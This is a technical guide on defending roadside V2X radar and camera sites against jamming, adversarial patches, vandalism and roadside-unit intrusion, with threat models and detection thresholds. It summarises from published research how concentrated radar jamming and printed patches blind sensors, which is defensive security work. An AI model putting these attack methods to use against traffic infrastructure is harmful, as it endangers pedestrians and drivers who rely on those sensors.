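# Protecting roadside radar and cameras for connected vehicles against jamming and adversarial patches

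## How roadside sensors serve connected vehicles and how they can be blinded

A roadside site is a fixed installation that monitors a stretch of road and radios what it detects to passing vehicles. It has sensors (cameras, radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), a computer in a cabinet near the kerb, and a radio called the roadside unit. A connected vehicle carries a matching radio. Communication between vehicles and their surroundings is called V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything".

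Roadside sensors can detect objects that a vehicle cannot see from its own position. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on an approaching car, while a camera on a mast across the junction may have a clear view. *V2X-Radar* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem as a main reason for recording the same scene from both an equipped car and an equipped roadside installation. Vehicles that act on roadside reports are also exposed to errors in them, which some people may want to cause. Blinding is any attack that makes a sensor, or the software that reads it, miss objects that are there.

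*Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asks manufacturers to consider radar jamming, radar spoofing and camera blinding, among other threats. The guidance is voluntary and covers motor vehicles and their equipment, so operators of roadside sites can only apply it by analogy.

### One pedestrian, from mast to message

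*An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Anowar, 2026) proposes a design for a signalised intersection that combines sensing and communication in one cabinet. Each approach has a lidar, a 77 GHz radar, a colour camera and a thermal camera, mounted 4 to 6 m up on the existing signal mast arms. Their fields of view overlap so that at least two kinds of sensor always cover every pedestrian or cyclist. Anowar has not tested the design in deployment and took the figures for the radio link's speed and reliability from other people's work.

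Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 m from one of these masts, behind a delivery van that hides her from an approaching car. The cabinet computer first processes each sensor's data separately. Neural networks search the colour and thermal images, another searches the lidar point cloud, and a clustering routine groups radar returns that lie close together.

Fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate. For vehicles, Anowar fuses decisions: each sensor produces a list of objects, and the software matches the lists. For pedestrians and cyclists, the design fuses features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes before it reaches a decision. The choice affects security because separate lists can be compared. If the radar list includes the woman and the camera list omits her, the mismatch suggests a problem, and a consistency check (a test of whether two sources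 that should see the same object agree) can detect it. Fused features mix the two sources, so they cannot be compared this way. Anowar's cabinet does run a detector on each sensor first, so the separate results are available if the software keeps them.

Fusion also needs the sensors to share a clock and a map. Yang and colleagues set their computers to GPS time and kept the time difference between the car's sensors and the roadside sensors under 20 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 28 cm in that time.

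The tracker links detections over time into the path of one object. It usually uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the woman's position in the next frame from her last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The computer calculates the time to collision from her track and the car's. In Anowar's table of responses, a time of 1.0 second or less triggers an emergency broadcast and turns all the signals red. The site also sends a sensor data sharing message, which lists the objects its sensors detect and is the closest US equivalent of the collective perception message. The car's data now includes the pedestrian behind the van, though the car's own sensors did not detect her.

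*Cooperative RADAR Sensors for the Digital Test Field A9 (KoRA9)* (Kohnert, Stähler and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ten 77 GHz radars on five poles, 45 m apart, beside the A9 motorway north of Munich. Each radar sent its own list of targets to a roadside computer, which grouped the targets into objects, tracked them, and then fused the tracks from different radars. The system worked through to the transmission to vehicles, but its coverage was patchy. Half an hour of data from one radar showed almost nothing in the third lane.

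### How the radar measures distance

Radars of this type are frequency-modulated. As Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, explain, the radar transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency climbs at a steady rate S. The echo from an object at range R comes back after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light, and by then the outgoing signal has climbed higher. The receiver mixes the two. What comes out is a steady tone at the difference between them, the beat frequency:

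f = 2SR/c

The A9 radars swept 150 MHz in 20.48 microseconds, so S was about 7.3 MHz per microsecond. An echo from the woman at 30 m would arrive 0.2 microseconds late and produce a beat frequency of about 1.5 MHz, while a car at 60 m would produce 2.9 MHz. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, turns these tones into separate peaks, one for each distance. Two objects merge into a single peak when they are closer together than c/2B, where B is the width of the sweep. This limit is 1 m for the A9 radars and 3.75 cm for the 4 GHz sweep in Iovescu and Rao's example.

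The radar measures speed by comparing successive chirps. As the woman walks, the beat frequency hardly changes, but at 76.5 GHz the phase of the tone shifts by about 18 degrees for every tenth of a millimetre she moves towards the radar.

Radar detection depends on a peak that stands out from the background noise, and people reflect radar weakly. Anowar cites a field comparison in Colorado Springs in which radar picked up vehicles at 400 m, far beyond its specified 275 m, but misclassified pedestrians and cyclists because they returned so little signal. A pedestrian covered by radar and one camera is therefore less protected than the presence of two kinds of sensor suggests.

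### How a detector finds a person in a picture

The detector is the neural network that finds objects in an image. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, represents each detection as a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, produce boxes and scores in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify each region.

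The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. With the threshold at 0.5, a pedestrian with a score of 0.4 is not passed on to the rest of the chain. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that printed clothing lowered mean confidence from 84% to 39% in front of a real surveillance camera.

Pedestrians at an intersection appear small in the image, so the detector has little information about them. In annotated images from three German intersections, Anowar found that 83% of pedestrian boxes covered less than 2,000 pixels. A box of 2,000 pixels, perhaps 30 by 65, fills about 0.2% of one of these 1280-by-720 images.

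One missed frame does little harm because the tracker can predict the path forward, but a long run of misses ends the track, and the woman drops out of the message. Huang and colleagues therefore optimised their pattern for long unbroken runs of misses. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) likewise counts a system failure only when a set number of consecutive frames are lost. In *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how sensor errors travel through the software of vehicles, drones and robots, and concluded that tracking can also turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

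### Average precision, attack success rate and adaptive attacks

The evidence on cameras often uses average precision (AP), which describes a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. As the confidence threshold is lowered, recall rises and precision tends to fall. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) defines AP as the area under the resulting curve. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true one by enough, usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Yang and colleagues report AP at overlaps of 0.5 and 0.7.

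For example, four pedestrians appear in a set of images, and the detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0, so the average over the four is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven undefended detectors averaged 31% AP at an overlap of 0.5, with a range of 5% to 65%, on photographs with patterns meant to hide people. These were general photographs of people and everyday scenes, not roadside footage. AP averages over confidence thresholds, but a site works at one, so the operator also needs the recall at that threshold.

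Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked objects or frames in which the detector fails. It is easier to misread than AP because each study defines failure in its own way. Huang and colleagues tested harmless patterns (plain white, plain grey, random noise) alongside their optimised one. When the required overlap was 0.5, the harmless patterns succeeded 13 to 17% of the time against YOLO-v2 and about 6% of the time against Faster R-CNN, while the optimised pattern reached 90% and 79%. When the required overlap was raised to 0.9, the plain white pattern scored 99% against YOLO-v2, because the detector rarely draws a box that exactly. An ASR therefore means very little without a harmless baseline and a stated overlap. For attacks that create false objects, *DisPatch* (2025) counts a success when at least one wrong box has a confidence over 0.3 and an overlap of 0.1 with the pattern.

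An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and works around it. An attacker may have a full copy of the detector without knowing that a filter sits in front of it, and many published defences look good because researchers tested them only against that kind of attacker. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences and found that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". A defence's score against older patterns is best read as a measure of how it performs against attacks that were not designed to beat it.

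### Three kinds of blinding, and spoofing

Jamming blinds a radar by transmitting energy in its frequency band. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, describe it as drowning out the legitimate signals. The added noise hides the weakest peaks first and shortens the radar's useful range. The radar therefore loses a pedestrian at the kerb before it loses the truck behind her, because her reflection is weaker.

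Optical dazzling and covering act on the camera itself. Strong light, infrared light or a laser corrupts the image, while paint, a bag or packed snow blocks the view. In both cases, the camera loses everything in the affected part of the picture.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector miss or misread an object. The camera still works and its image stays sharp. The detector still finds other pedestrians but misses the person or vehicle carrying the pattern. An ordinary print should not disturb a radar echo, so it is worth pairing the camera with radar.

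Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals so that it reports objects that are not there or misplaces real ones. It can differ only slightly from blinding. Kohnert and colleagues simulated unintentional interference between two radars. Chirps that nearly matched the affected radar's produced a ghost target that resembled a real one. When the other radar swept at a different rate, which they thought was probably the most common case, the noise floor rose instead. Patch attacks divide the same way, into what Zheng and colleagues call hiding attacks and appearing attacks. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Zhang and colleagues classify radar jamming as spoofing.

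In the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues traced through vehicle software, attacks that hid a real object led to a collision, while those that created a false one mostly led to needless braking. In either case, the error must survive sensor fusion, and many of the paths work only where the attacked sensor operates alone or dominates the others.

### What is different at the roadside

Nearly all of this research concerns vehicles. The survey by Khan and colleagues covers only vehicles, and the one by Zhang and colleagues covers single vehicles, drones and ground robots. Huang and colleagues are a rare exception, and they describe their attack framework as the first designed specifically for infrastructure-mounted pedestrian detection.

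The biggest difference from sensors on vehicles is that roadside sensors do not move. Lane markings, lamp posts and stop lines stay in the same place, so the operator knows what a normal image looks like. Kohnert and colleagues used this in their tracker. Vehicles spent less than two seconds in each radar's field of view, so the software started every track with the known lane direction and an assumed speed of 80 km/h. A fixed scene also helps attackers. Zhang and colleagues note that patches work less well on moving targets because the view changes while the printed pattern stays the same. Mounting the camera on a mast removes some of that difficulty, and anyone can study its position for as long as they like.

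Roadside cameras look down at a steep angle. Huang and colleagues mounted their outdoor camera at 5 m and placed people 5 to 30 m away, so it viewed them at downward angles from 45° to about 9.5°. Most earlier patches were designed and tested for frontal, street-level views, so the attack and defence figures from that work may not hold for a camera on a mast.

Some roadside sensors are mounted low instead, such as the A9 radars at 1.3 m. If they had been any lower, the guard rail would have been in the way, the beam could have passed under trucks, and cleared snow could have buried the sensors. Mounting them higher raised the concern that a sensor might become a projectile in a crash. At 1.3 m, passing trucks often hid other vehicles, and anyone on foot can reach the equipment.

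A driver may notice a dirty windscreen camera or an unusual dashboard warning, but roadside equipment is unattended, and a cabinet at a junction can go weeks without a visit. Dirt, snow and vandalism produce similar symptoms, so one alarm can cover all of them.

Finally, one site serves many vehicles. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) warns that a compromised roadside unit can send incorrect perception data and so influence every vehicle in its coverage area. Blinding the sensors has the same reach without requiring a break-in, and the incorrect messages still carry valid credentials.

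### Why an undetected failure is worse than a reported one

In an undetected failure, a site stops detecting road users without registering the fault, so it reports a clear road just as it would if the road were empty. A site that no longer detects the woman behind the van will send no message and keep the signal phase normal, as the low-risk row in Anowar's table prescribes.

As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind the van on 2 of every 100 approaches, and a working site detects 95% of them and never reports one who is not there. When that site reports a clear road, the chance that a pedestrian is there anyway is 0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98), or about 0.1%, so a car can reasonably go faster. If an attacker blinds the site without triggering an alarm, it reports a clear road every time. The car still drives as if the risk were 0.1%, but the real risk is 2%, twenty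 times higher. If the site had reported its failure, the car would have driven as if the risk were 2%, as it does at any junction without sensors.

The gap grows as a site's detection rate rises, reaching about a hundredfold at 99%, so a more trusted site does more damage when it fails silently.

When a site reports a failure, every vehicle in range loses its service. An attacker can therefore cut off the service by provoking a failure, and frequent false alarms have the same effect. The vehicles can still rely on their own sensors and caution, as they did before the site existed.

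Of the three kinds of blinding, an adversarial patch is the most likely to go unnoticed. Jamming strong enough to matter changes the radar's noise level, a covered lens changes the whole picture, and the site can measure either change. A patch changes a few hundred pixels in an otherwise normal image, and the only other sign of it in the camera's output is a missing detection box.

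## Deciding which attacks to plan for and how much loss is tolerable

A site cannot guard equally well against everyone, so its operator writes a threat model, a short list of the attackers that the site must withstand. For each attacker, the operator describes what they can reach, what they know about the equipment, whether they can disable two sensors at once, and whether they want the site to miss one object or to stop working altogether. Records of past attacks help rank the entries, though most concern speed cameras and traffic-light sensors because V2X sites are still uncommon.

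### Attacks on the mast

Most recorded attacks targeted the sensors themselves and needed only simple tools. In January 2019, France's interior minister announced that protesters had disabled almost 60% of the country's 3,200 speed cameras (BBC, *Yellow vests knock out 60% of all speed cameras in France*). Many were covered with paint or black tape. Two months later, the minister put the figure at up to 75%, according to *Speed camera vandalism in France* (2019) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). France then ordered 400 new cameras on 4 m towers, meant to be harder to attack. By August, vandals had damaged dozens of them, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019). Anowar's design places its sensors at 4 to 6 m, so height alone would not protect them.

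Recent attacks in England suggest that a site that warns drivers about pedestrians could face hostility even though, unlike a speed camera, it produces no fines. During 2026, people calling themselves Blade Runners have been cutting the wires of sensors on top of traffic lights because they believe the devices cause cancer and carry out mass surveillance. The sensors count vehicles and pedestrians and do not record faces or number plates. Antena 3's *O nouă isterie în Marea Britanie*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, puts the damage at nearly 200 detectors in Cambridge and ten in a single week in Sleaford. In Ilfracombe, Devon, a woman in her sixties cut the wires from an extending ladder while a man in his seventies held it. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did this woman climb up to traffic lights to cut wires?* (2026) cites council figures showing damage at about 50 sites in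 Cambridgeshire, with 20 junctions and crossings hit in one week.

Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026) describes the lights' sensors as a radar-like system that tracks several moving objects with a fixed antenna. Cutting the cable is therefore the best-documented way to disable a roadside radar.

Surveillance does not reliably deter vandals. Libertatea's *Oamenii s-au enervat și au distrus radarul* reports that a Warsaw speed camera was wrecked in February 2025 and again, with an axe, that April. The authorities reinstalled it on 23 December with round-the-clock video monitoring, and somebody sprayed it with paint eleven days later. In Bellevue, Washington, vandals hit four of eight new speed cameras within days of installation, according to KIRO 7's *Half of Bellevue’s new traffic speed cameras vandalized* (2026). Attackers may not need to reach the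 camera. UKNIP's *ANPR Camera Shot with Air Rifle on Akers Way in Swindon* reports that somebody destroyed a traffic-monitoring camera from a distance. An operator should plan for an attack soon after opening and for repeated attacks at the same mast.

### Attacks on the cabinet and the radio

An attacker who controls the roadside unit can do more than a vandal, because vehicles trust its messages. Gaines (2025), in *Roadside to Everyone*, published seven flaws in two models of roadside unit made by Kapsch TrafficCom. Four screws held each unit's cover, and brief physical access was enough to gain complete and lasting control. One flaw, recorded in the US government's vulnerability database as *CVE-2025-25732* (NIST, 2025), lets an attacker replace the stored password data and gain the highest privileges. Gaines never heard back from the vendor. The company's units are deployed in Colorado,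 Ohio, Spain and Australia, according to Gaines, though some of those may be a newer model. Gaines tested the units on a bench, which shows that the weaknesses exist but not whether anyone has used them on a street.

Attackers have tampered with other roadside electronics. *Evaluation of Attack Vectors and Risks in Automobiles and Road Infrastructure* (Brewer and Dimitoglou, 2020) describes a 2014 case in which one person could alter eleven highway signs in three US states because the operators had left the manufacturer's default password in place. Twelve years later, the same mistake let someone change the audio messages at two pedestrian crossings in Denver, according to CBS News' *Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging*. The push-buttons there were new, still bagged, and not yet meant to be in use, so a site needs its own passwords before its equipment is powered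 on.

Some attacks on the radio need no physical contact. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44905* (2026) reports that a malformed message could crash Vanetza, open-source software for the European V2X protocols. The developers have since fixed the flaw, but anyone within range could still disable the radio of an operator who has not installed the fix.

The list of possible attackers should also include the supplier. In August 2026 Slovakia's National Security Authority (Národný bezpečnostný úrad) warned about several models of roadside speed meter with cameras. Its *Varovanie* (2026) reports remote-access functions that the supplier had set up in advance and the user could not fully inspect. The authority found them on one borrowed sample of one model, so the finding may not hold for every product named in the warning.

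### Jamming and patches so far appear only in experiments

There is no known public record of anyone jamming a deployed roadside traffic radar. The nearest precedent is in *New Kind of Traffic Jam* (Dees, 1995), which describes drivers who used homemade or purchased jammers against police speed radar. Most police radars of the time had a light that warned the officer of interference, but an unattended roadside radar needs to detect and report it automatically.

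Jamming of satellite navigation is better documented, and *Time Frequency Analysis of GNSS Jamming Events Detected on US Highways* analyses real cases. A roadside site that sets its sensors' clock by satellite may lose accurate timing when a jammer passes, unless it has a backup time source.

The published patch attacks are likewise researchers' own trials. The lack of reported real attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a site may never notice a successful patch. Brewer and Dimitoglou also found "a distinct absence of real, malicious and successful attacks" on vehicles, and suggested that one reason may be that connected infrastructure is still immature. If so, attacks may become more common as more sites are built.

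Attack experiments apply to roadside sensors better than one might expect. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that most tests with real sensors keep both attacker and sensor stationary. These tests leave out the difficulty of aiming at a moving car, but that difficulty does not arise with a fixed roadside sensor. *Stationary Case Studies* reports one such test, in which the attacker and radar were fixed and a vehicle drove away at about 20 mph, and gives an infrastructure sensor at a stop light as an example of equipment at risk. Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* describes related work in which attacks succeeded against radars in cars at road speed.

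### What the attacker knows, and how many sensors fail

It is safest to assume the attacker knows the equipment. Anyone can photograph a camera from the pavement, and Gaines acquired six roadside units for testing. Keeping the radar's settings secret helps little, because the attacker in the stationary tests estimated them from the radar's signal in real time. Secrecy is more useful for passwords, keys and alarm thresholds, which the operator can change if they leak.

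Whether two sensors fail together depends largely on how the operator installed them. Covering a lens stops only the camera. Highways Magazine's *Rise in French road deaths blamed on speed camera vandalism* (2019) reports a French minister's complaint that masked speed cameras took no photographs but went on recording speeds. Cutting a cable that feeds a whole mast arm, however, stops everything on it. If the radar and camera had separate power feeds or were on different masts, a vandal would have to climb twice to disable both.

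A single object can deceive two sensors. Li and colleagues cite a 3D-printed shape that misled a vehicle's combined camera and lidar. A camera and radar together are harder to defeat with one object, so an attacker would probably bring a patch for the camera and a jammer for the radar.

Such an attacker wants the site to miss a particular person or vehicle, whereas the vandals in the record wanted the equipment to stop working and usually didn't try to hide that it had. Someone who wears a patterned shirt to avoid surveillance would also drop out of the site's messages, even without intending to attack the site.

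A threat model for a signalised junction like Anowar's might look like this.

| Attacker | Must reach | Must know | What the site loses | Likely aim | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal with paint or cutters | Mast | Nothing | One sensor, or all on a shared cable | Outage | Hundreds of cases |
| Intruder at the roadside unit | Unit or cabinet | A published flaw or a default password | Control of its messages | Outage or false messages | Flaws published; signs and crossings altered |
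| Sender of malformed messages | Radio range | Which software runs | The radio | Outage | Flaw published, since fixed |
| Jammer in a parked vehicle | Radar's beam | Frequency band | Radar, weakest echoes first | Missed object or outage | Experiments |
| Wearer or carrier of a patch | Camera's view | Something about the detector | Camera, for that object | Missed object | Experiments |
| Jammer and patch together | Both | Both | Both sensors, for that object | Missed object | None known |

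Ranking attacks only by frequency would put vandalism first and leave jamming and adversarial patches for later. The ranking changes when it also accounts for how long each attack goes unnoticed. An operator would notice a severed cable immediately, while a patch on a van parked in view of the camera could hide that van for days. The operator therefore needs cheap, fast detection of the common attacks and more elaborate checks for the rare ones.

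In the last row, where both sensors are defeated, few sites could keep tracking a pedestrian. But strong jamming raises the radar's noise level whatever happens to the camera, so a reasonable compromise is to require the site to report that it can no longer track pedestrians.

### How early a warning must arrive

A driver who receives a warning first reacts and then brakes. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, the car covers

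d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. Dividing by v gives the time before the conflict by which the warning must arrive, where the conflict is the moment the car would reach the pedestrian's path at unchanged speed:

T = t + v/2a

We assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The table also includes braking at 4 m/s² for a wet road.

| Speed | Braking rate | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total | Warning needed |
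|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 20.8 m | 16.1 m | 36.9 m | 2.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 20.8 m | 24.1 m | 44.9 m | 3.2 s |
| 80 km/h | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 41.2 m | 74.5 m | 3.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 4 m/s² | 33.3 m | 61.7 m | 95.1 m | 4.3 s |

The emergency broadcast in Anowar's table goes out 1.0 second or less before impact, which is too late to prevent this collision. At 50 km/h, the car is then less than 14 m away and needs 16 m to brake. Even if it braked instantly, it would reach the woman's path at about 18 km/h, so a site also needs an earlier warning.

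The woman behind the van walks at perhaps 1.4 m/s, so when the warning is due, 2.7 seconds before the conflict, she is about 3.8 m from the point where the two paths cross. If that point is 3 m from the kerb, she is still on the pavement. The sensors must therefore cover the pavement, and the software must warn about people who have not yet stepped off it, including some who never will.

### Three requirements

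The difference between when the site could first see her and when the warning is due is the loss that the site can tolerate. Suppose the sensors cover the last 7 m of her route, which takes her 5 seconds. Suppose also that the software needs 0.5 seconds to confirm a new track, and that computing and sending the message takes 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the slack is

5 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 2.7 = 1.5 seconds

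At 80 km/h the margin shrinks to 0.8 seconds. On a wet road at that speed it is slightly negative, so the warning would be late even without an attack, and the operator would have to extend the sensors' view or lower the speed limit.

The slack sets the longest permitted gap in a track. For a camera that takes ten images a second, 1.5 seconds is 15 consecutive misses, and 0.8 seconds is eight. The tracker's predictions can bridge a gap for somebody already walking, but not reliably for somebody who was standing at the kerb when the gap began, because the tracker keeps predicting that the person is standing there. The limit should therefore not rely on prediction. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to produce long gaps, so an average detection rate is no substitute for this limit.

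The same calculation gives the longest tolerable delay before the site reports that it is blind. In the worst case, the sensors fail just before the software confirms the woman's track, and the approaching car must be warned within 1.5 seconds that the report of a clear road is unreliable. Some checks will need longer than that to tell an attack from a passing disturbance, and the operator can estimate the added risk. With 600 cars an hour on the approach and a hidden pedestrian on 2% of approaches, as in the earlier invented example, a one-minute delay covers ten cars and an average of 0.2 encounters with a hidden pedestrian. One such attack a month, a deliberately pessimistic rate, would produce 2.4 encounters a year. A ten-second delay would cut that to 0.4. If nobody noticed an attack for a fortnight and 6,000 cars a day used the approach, there would be nearly 1,700 encounters. Most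 would end without a collision because drivers also watch the road, but the comparison supports accepting a delay of some seconds for rare attacks and refusing any that lasts until the next maintenance visit.

The third requirement is a limit on false alarms per day, meaning reports that the site's sensors are blinded when they are working. During each one, passing cars face the same risk as at a junction without sensors, which is tolerable for a short time. If the site takes five minutes to recover, it loses 0.35% of its service time with one false alarm a day and 7% with twenty. One a day is a sensible starting point. A check that runs ten times a second runs 864,000 times a day, so to meet that limit it can raise a false alarm only about once in a million runs.

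Waiting for ten failures in a row takes one second, which fits within the slack at 50 km/h. If errors were independent, each check could then be wrong a quarter of the time. But real errors come in clusters, because low sun or a lorry parked in front of the camera spoils hundreds of images in a row, so the operator has to count false alarms in weeks of recordings from the site, in different weather.

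Even with one false alarm a day and one real attack a month, only about 3% of alarms would be real. An engineer sent out for every alarm would soon start responding more slowly. The system should therefore send the message to vehicles automatically and withdraw it automatically when the checks pass again, and an engineer should visit the site only if an alarm persists or recurs.

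## Keeping a radar usable under jamming

Jamming usually reduces a radar's range without disabling it. A short calculation gives the remaining range and the noise level at which the radar can no longer detect a pedestrian.

### How noise shortens the range

A radar echo has power K/R⁴, where R is the distance to the object and K depends on the radar's power, its antenna and how well the object reflects. The power falls this fast because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. Without a jammer, the radar detects the object if the echo exceeds the receiver's own noise N by some factor T, so the maximum range R0 satisfies K/R0⁴ = TN.

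Interference unrelated to the radar's own transmission acts like extra noise, as Al-Hourani, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Geometry Methods for Modelling Automotive Radar Interference*, explain. Its power I adds to N, so the new maximum range satisfies K/R⁴ = T(N + I). Dividing one equation by the other gives

R/R0 = (1 + I/N)^(-1/4)

Engineers state the interference-to-noise ratio I/N in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times. At 20 dB, a radar that detects cars at 200 m keeps 101^(-1/4), or 32%, of its range, which is 63 m. At 30 dB it keeps 36 m.

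Even without jamming, the same radar detects a pedestrian at a shorter range than a car, 63 m if she reflects a hundredth as much.

| Interference-to-noise ratio | Range for a car | Range for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 200 m | 63 m |
| 0 dB | 168 m | 53 m |
| 10 dB | 110 m | 35 m |
| 20 dB | 63 m | 20 m |
| 30 dB | 36 m | 11 m |

The woman behind the van is 30 m from the mast. On these assumptions, the radar stops detecting her once the total noise has risen by 13 dB. It still detects cars out to about 95 m, so an operator who saw cars on the screen would think the radar was working.

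The jammer also has a distance advantage because its signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's signal travels out and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power. Once the interference is much stronger than the noise, moving the jammer four times farther away only doubles the radar's detection range.

Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, measured the effect at General Motors with up to 30 real interfering radars. In one outdoor test, 15 low-power units at 5 to 15 m imitated long-range car radars at 55 to 165 m. They raised the noise floor by 6.5 dB, which reduces range by 31% according to the formula. With 30 interferers, a different radar's range dropped from 200 m to 80 m, equivalent to a noise floor rise of about 16 dB. Its signal fell most steeply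 when the team switched on the last ten units, whose chirps resembled its own.

These tests reproduced ordinary traffic. For deliberate jamming, Han and colleagues describe an experiment that jammed a Tesla Model S's radar in its 76–77 GHz band. None of this evidence comes from a fixed traffic radar, though the formula does not depend on where the radar is mounted.

Keeping a radar usable under jamming depends on the receiver still working. A strong enough signal saturates the receiver, so its output stays at the maximum and no echo gets through at any range. The software can detect this easily because many samples sit at the maximum value.

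### Recognising that the radar is jammed

Moderate jamming is easier to miss because of how most radars set their detection threshold. The usual method is cell-averaging constant false alarm rate detection (CA-CFAR). The radar sorts echoes into cells by distance and speed, averages the power in the cells around each one, and reports an object only if the power in its cell is well above that average. The threshold therefore rises with the noise.

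Longman and colleagues compared two radars in a shielded chamber. The fixed-threshold radar filled its output with false objects when the interference started. The CA-CFAR radar showed no false objects but detected fewer real ones. At a roadside site, that failure goes undetected, although an engineer would normally prefer the CA-CFAR radar.

The site can use the noise estimate that the radar already computes to track how far the radar can see under jamming. It records the normal noise floor and measures any rise above it. If the noise rises by Δ dB, the detection range falls from its normal value R0 to R0 × 10^(-Δ/40). The computer can therefore continuously update the range at which the radar can detect a car or a person, and can stop advertising pedestrian detection while still reporting nearby cars.

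This costs very little if the radar outputs the noise figure. Two of the three radars that Longman and colleagues tested output only detections, so buyers should ask whether a radar provides the figure. If it doesn't, the operator can fix a corner reflector (a metal shape that returns a strong echo) to a pole in the radar's view and track the strength of the echo. Longman and colleagues used such reflectors as reference targets.

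Passing cars carry radars too, so the alarm level has to sit above everyday interference. The 15 imitated car radars raised the noise by 6.5 dB, and the radar loses the woman at 30 m when the noise rises by 13 dB. A reasonable starting point is an alarm that goes off when the noise stays at least 10 dB above normal for ten frames in a row, to be adjusted after some weeks of recordings at the site. Ten frames take 0.7 seconds at 15 frames a second, which fits within the 1.5 seconds of slack calculated earlier for a 50 km/h road. If heavy traffic sets off the alarm, the early warning is still justified, because at a 10 dB rise the radar can detect a pedestrian only out to about 35 m, just beyond the woman's position.

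A radar can test for interference more directly by switching off its transmitter and listening with its receiver, since any signal it then picks up comes from another source. Listening during the existing pauses between frames takes no time away from measurement. Jin and Cao (2019), in *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation using Adaptive Noise Canceller*, found an indicator that works even during transmission. A quadrature receiver separates positive from negative beat frequencies, and real echoes appear only on the positive side, so power on the negative side indicates interference. Not every radar has such a receiver.

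An attacker can avoid the listening test by transmitting only while the radar does. The noise floor during transmission still rises, so the site should run both checks. The radar can also skip chirps at random, so that an attacker who predicts the next chirp sometimes transmits during a gap. Skipping one chirp in fifty loses less than 0.1 dB of signal.

Concentrated interference is a more serious problem. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built an attacker in *MadRadar*, the Duke University work mentioned earlier. It learned a radar's settings from six frames, then added clutter only around the distance and speed of the chosen object. CA-CFAR raised its threshold there, and the radar lost a real car 50 m away as soon as the attack began. Such an attack may hardly change the average noise across the whole radar picture. The prototype did not transmit in the 77 GHz band because the hardware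 would have been too expensive. But *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76–78 GHz, including noise shaped to hide physical objects.

Unlike a car's radar, a roadside radar stays in one place, so it can partly defend itself by storing the normal noise estimate for every cell, hour by hour, and raising an alarm when a group of cells departs from it. Passing traffic also changes those cells, so this check takes longer to detect jamming reliably than the overall noise alarm does.

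Neither check detects an attacker who transmits nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that passive tags made of metamaterial, a structure engineered to alter reflections, can also hide objects. Hunt and colleagues consider such tags limited because each must be designed for one radar configuration and one environment. A roadside radar keeps the same settings and surroundings for years, so this limitation protects it less than it protects a car.

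### Cutting out the corrupted samples

Once the site detects interference, the cheapest fix is in software. After mixing, the receiver keeps only a narrow band of beat frequencies. An interfering chirp whose frequency rises at a different rate from the radar's own crosses that band quickly, so it corrupts only a few samples, which the software can delete.

Suppose a radar's chirp rises at 26 MHz per microsecond for 19 microseconds and its receiver keeps a band 25 MHz wide, roughly like one of the radars in the General Motors tests. If an interfering chirp rises at 10 MHz per microsecond, the frequency difference between the two changes by 16 MHz per microsecond. It therefore crosses the band in about 1.6 microseconds and corrupts 8% of the samples. Deleting those samples reduces the signal by 0.4 dB, which shortens the detection range by 2%. The gap also smears strong echoes slightly, so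 a truck's echo can hide a pedestrian next to it.

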